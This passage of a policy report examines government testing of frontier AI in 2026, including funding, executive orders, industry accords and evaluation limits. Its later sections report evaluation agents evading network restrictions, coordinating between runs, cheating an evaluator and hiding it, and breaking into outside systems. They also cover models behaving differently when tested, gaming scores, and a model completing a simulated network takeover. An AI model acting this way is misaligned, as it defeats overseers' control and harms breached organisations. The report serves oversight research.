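Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $250,000 a year per employee, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. If CAISI spent the $10 million on chips instead, at the $2 an hour used earlier for Apertus, it would get 5 million chip-hours, less than Switzerland used for its final training run. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, and other agencies lend CAISI experts, so its position is a little better than these figures suggest.

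Leading AI companies advertise base salaries of $300,000 or more, plus shares, for experienced researchers. The institutes have still hired some very good people. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, became the American institute's head of AI safety.

The US AI Safety Institute has had trouble keeping people. In January 2025 a White House memo suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees still on probation, a group that included nearly everyone at the institute. The dismissals didn't happen, but Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued that they would have destroyed a capacity the government would then have had to rebuild. The first director left in February 2025, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired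 him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

In November 2026, the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass a company or the president. Others think the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. The critics have the better argument for now, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. If it published them, outside experts could at least notice conclusions that didn't match the results. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

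### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* explains that they build on August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after public release and do related research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified facilities, where officials can ask weapons-related questions that they could not show to a company's ordinary staff.

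Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards or none. If a tester asks the public version how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could answer correctly without it. That matters because a criminal may find a way around the safeguard, and a spy who steals the weights can remove it. A complete evaluation therefore tests both versions.

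NIST's announcement mentions no minimum test period, no duty to publish and no right to delay a release. A developer that disliked a result could apparently release the model anyway.

Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* connects the timing of the agreements to a press report from the day before that the White House was considering reviewing new models before release. It also suggests that the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and preferred to sign. Fear may explain part of their decision, but Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, under a president who was not threatening them.

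### The order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May but withdrew it because he worried it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar version on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a process in which security agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's ability to hack computers and choose a threshold. A developer can ask whether its model crosses that threshold, and the director of the NSA decides. If it does, the model is a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure,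 who may use the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days run until the developer's planned release to those partners, which isn't necessarily a public launch, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. The order also sets a threshold only for hacking ability, not for biological weapons, even though CAISI's remit includes them.

The order gave CAISI a smaller role than it had seemed to have in May, when NIST called it industry's primary government contact for testing. The NSA director now makes the central decision, and the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies the designers of the process must consult.

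The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported the next day that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry could not see the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

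People briefed on the framework described some of it to the press. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the developer limits its own employees' access, stores the model in a high-security environment and keeps detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

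The framework excludes open models. If the aim is to catch dangers before release, open models need testing more than closed ones do. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a safeguard the same day, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The administration may have reasoned that delay would hurt American open models in their competition with Chinese ones. It may also have thought that no current open model was capable enough to need testing.

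Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its test questions, developers could train on them and attackers could learn which threats concern it. But this doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for a trusted partner, which companies need to know in order to plan.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. The NSA also had both jobs under the Orange Book, but it published that standard, so vendors could at least argue about its meaning.

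### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline to comply with the Commerce Department's ban on their use by foreign nationals.

The ban did not legally contradict the June executive order. The order states only that its section on testing does not authorise a mandatory licence, and it does not affect the powers that departments have under other laws, such as export control law. Under that law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a new restriction on a company by letter, without a public hearing.

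A ban on foreign users can easily end up cutting off everyone. Anthropic had customers around the world, and many more inside the United States whose nationality it had never needed to know. Taking the models offline was probably the only quick way to be sure of complying.

The withdrawal was temporary, and later versions of Fable were on sale by the end of the year. The episode still undermined the voluntary system. Before submitting its next model, a developer now has to consider that officials who dislike what they find can use a law with no 30-day limit. The developer might cooperate more to stay on good terms, or it might show the testers less. Officials could reduce that risk by stating when a test result would lead to an export restriction and how a company could appeal.

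### The September accord

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, was not among the signatories. The accord has four layers, which Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that a model breaks into other systems.
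2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, names no supervising agency or auditors, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking with self-regulation.

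Supporters compare the accord to financial auditing, in which a company also pays the firm that checks it. But financial auditors follow detailed accounting standards and can lose their licence or be sued for missing a fraud, while AI auditors have no agreed standard yet. AI auditors would also need the company's permission to see almost anything, and Associated Press points out that developers can limit evaluators' access or do without them.

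Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. These evaluators could notice problems that a visitor would never hear about. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, object that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They want companies to begin by publishing who inside can halt a training run or a release, and whether anyone has ever used that power. Publishing this would take little effort and would let government customers know whom to contact.

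The table shows what the public could see of each measure by early December.

| Measure | What it was meant to do | Visible result |
|---|---|---|
| May agreements | Let CAISI test models before release | A total of more than 40 evaluations, counted on the day of the announcement; no more public reports on particular systems |
| June order | Bring the strongest models to the government for up to 30 days | A completed framework that the White House has not published |
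| June export control order | Keep two models from foreign nationals | A temporary withdrawal and later versions on sale |
| September accord | Add internal and outside checks at the main developers | A meeting on 3 December that set deadlines |

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the companies' deadlines. They agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting by then. After nine weeks, the accord had produced a timetable, but it was too early to judge the audits.

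### A British test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, UK AISI published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had worried officials. The most informative test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network.

The attack has 32 steps. The model begins with a foothold and little information, explores the network, steals passwords, moves from one machine to the next and takes over the whole network. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it the tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

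Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step simulation, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not succeed on a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment.

This test measured the model's ability. UK AISI did not report a corresponding result for an ordinary customer's account with Anthropic's safeguards running, and does not appear to have published the safeguard settings it used. The simulated network had no defenders monitoring it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

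The test shows that this model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network with little human help. An official deciding whether to buy it for an agency's security team should therefore expect it to be useful for finding weaknesses, but should not give it access to important systems without strict limits on what it can reach. The agency also has good reason to fix its own network quickly, because criminals may soon have a similar model.

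The official can't conclude that the model would beat a well-defended network, or that a criminal with a normal subscription could use it this way. The test also doesn't measure how well the model summarises medical records, or whether it would attack without instructions, because the testers instructed it to attack.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the model has the same chance of success each time, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). This uncertainty matters a lot to a buyer who wants to know how often a tool will work, but hardly matters to an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

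In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts and completed the industrial simulation. The 95% interval for six out of ten is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier interval, so this result alone does not prove that the newer version was better. Its success on the industrial simulation makes an improvement much more likely.

### Why test results are hard to rely on

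The British example shows two problems. A customer who read the April report in June might have been using a different model from the one tested, under the same name. A test that no model had passed at the start of April was also already losing its value as a measure of progress, because a simulation that the best models usually finish can't show which of them is more dangerous. Testers then have to build a harder one, which can take months.

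Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions can end up in training data. In July NIST announced a platform that grades models on data reserved for testing (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This should make cheating harder, but each set of questions becomes less secret every time a developer's servers process it, so NIST will need a steady supply of new questions.

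According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models for testing as close to release as possible. The government then tests nearly the same model that customers will use, but has little time to investigate a strange result before the planned launch. Testing an earlier version would allow more time, but later training could change the results. The sensible compromise seems to be testing an early version thoroughly and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

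A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told evaluators that it suspected a test, and a model could suspect one without writing it down. If a benefits agency uses an obviously fake database to test whether an AI agent will delete records without permission, the agent might behave perfectly in the test but not with the real database. Testers can use copies of real work and compare the model's behaviour in more and less realistic settings, but neither method proves that the model didn't notice the test.

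A model's final answer alone can mislead testers. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight and still make a huge mistake along the way. Testers need to read the whole record of what the agent did, which can run to thousands of steps, and many will use another AI model to help.

Testing itself became dangerous in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. After the company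 wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude had reached the internet from an outside evaluator's test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems. The rate was about one incident per 35,000 transcripts. A nuclear laboratory would not accept that rate for escapes of dangerous material, and it runs far fewer experiments than AI evaluators run tests.

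These failures are worrying for a tester with $10 million a year, because OpenAI had more money and engineers than any government institute and its environment still failed. A realistic hacking test has to give the model real tools and a realistic network, which makes escape easier, but a very tightly sealed environment may hide what the model can do. A government that tests these models on a network connected to anything sensitive would be taking a serious risk.

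NIST, the NSA and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for such incidents on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies advise organisations to assume agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The agencies recommend disposable machines, strict lists of permitted connections and a fast way to shut an agent down. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. This excludes cases where an agent obeys an instruction that a criminal has hidden in a web page, so a buyer should ask about both kinds of incident.

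### Remedies and what is wrong with them

Higher pay is the simplest remedy. Fifty researchers at $400,000 each would cost $20 million, which is twice CAISI's present budget but a fifth of the annual ceiling on the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. The usual objection is that this would be unfair to other public servants, such as surgeons and fighter pilots. Britain has handled this with a special allowance for technical staff. A more serious objection is that higher pay would not have helped the director who lost his job within days, and people with good alternatives may care more about some protection from politics than about a raise.

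Secondments bring in experts for a year or two while their employer holds their job open. An engineer from a frontier developer would know where models fail and how to find those failures. But she would expect to return, might still own shares worth millions, and could end up judging a competitor's unreleased model. Recruiting from universities carries less risk of such conflicts of interest. In 2024 the American institute took on Rob Reich, a Stanford professor on public service leave, as a senior adviser. But academics have less recent experience of building the largest models. A secondment scheme would probably need both groups, with developers' staff kept away from decisions about particular companies.

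Accredited private evaluators could expand capacity faster than a ministry can hire. Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with Nvidia. It also draws on more than 23,000 people who compete to make models misbehave. One test measures how often a model games the scoring instead of doing the task. The company reports that the best Anthropic and OpenAI models did this 0.7% to 9.5% of the time.

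Private evaluators can have the same conflict of interest as the Common Criteria's laboratories. Gray Swan, for example, does private work for AI developers. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. Those are good precautions, but the developers are still its customers. A government could remove much of the conflict by charging developers a fee and assigning their evaluators, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

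The Federation of American Scientists recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA director that he had set a threshold badly.

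Mandatory access would remove the weakest part of the present system, which is the developer's power to refuse. Congress could require any developer above a certain size to give testers a model, a version without safeguards and a set number of days to test them. Developers would object that every extra copy or login creates another chance for theft, and that officials could use a hostile test to punish a company. The second fear is reasonable after the events of 2026. The law could let testers work on the developer's own servers and give companies a quick appeal to a court. Such a law would be harder for Britain to impose, because a developer could respond by delaying its releases there.

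The last remedy, the safety case, puts the burden of proof on the developer, who argues in writing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and gives evidence for each step. A developer claiming that a model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon would have to show either that the model lacks the knowledge or that safeguards stop people from getting it. If the developer relied on safeguards, it would also have to show what happens if they fail. Officials would look for the weakest step in the argument instead of building their own assessment from scratch. Britain already uses safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

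A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case, written largely by the manufacturer, had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. An AI developer under pressure to launch would be similarly tempted to assume its model is safe. Safety cases therefore need competent reviewers, so they can't replace the institutes' staff.

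Of these measures, mandatory access would probably change the most in the long run. But more money and secure jobs for testers should come first, because a legal right to test a model is of little use to an office with nobody to run the test.

### Using test results in a purchase

The agencies that buy most AI systems don't test frontier models, and many of their purchasing officials can't read a classified report. They need a short unclassified summary that lists the exact model version, the tests, the number of runs and the safeguard settings. CAISI could write one without revealing any test questions. The contract terms described earlier could require the supplier to provide the remaining information.

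The official would then compare the summary with the job the model would do. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies set "if-then" triggers in advance and review them every three or six months. Under these triggers, a particular finding automatically leads to tighter controls or suspension. Xavier offers no evidence that this works better, but an official who decides before the bids arrive what would rule out a model is harder to sway with a low price.

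The triggers for an AI agent that repairs software on an agency's network might look like this.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The tests covered an older version | Delay network access until someone repeats the main tests |
| Strong hacking ability, but no unauthorised actions in trials | Buy, with access limited to named machines and full logs |
| Any attempt to leave the permitted machines | No network access; staff may use the model only for advice |
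| The developer refuses outside testing | Exclude it from this job, though perhaps not from drafting letters |

The agency also needs its own trial, because no national institute will test how a model handles that agency's software. A simple rule can help the official decide how many jobs to test. If an agent completes a number of test jobs without failure, the official can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below three divided by that number. Completing 300 test jobs without failure would therefore suggest a rate below 1%. At that rate, an agency that ran 10,000 jobs a year could still see up to 100 failures, so it would want 3,000 test jobs without failure, which would lower the limit to 10 failures a year.

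This calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real work and that the model behaves the same way in both. Neither assumption is safe, so the agency should start the agent on a few unimportant machines and add others as its track record grows. The agency should also repeat a sample of the trials whenever the developer updates the model.

Agencies could reward good evidence as well as penalise its absence. An agency could give extra points to a developer that lets CAISI or another independent tester examine the version on offer, much as the Army favoured bidders that offered more data rights for its Stryker gun system. A small developer might not be able to get a testing slot, so the agency should accept a test by any competent evaluator that the developer doesn't control.
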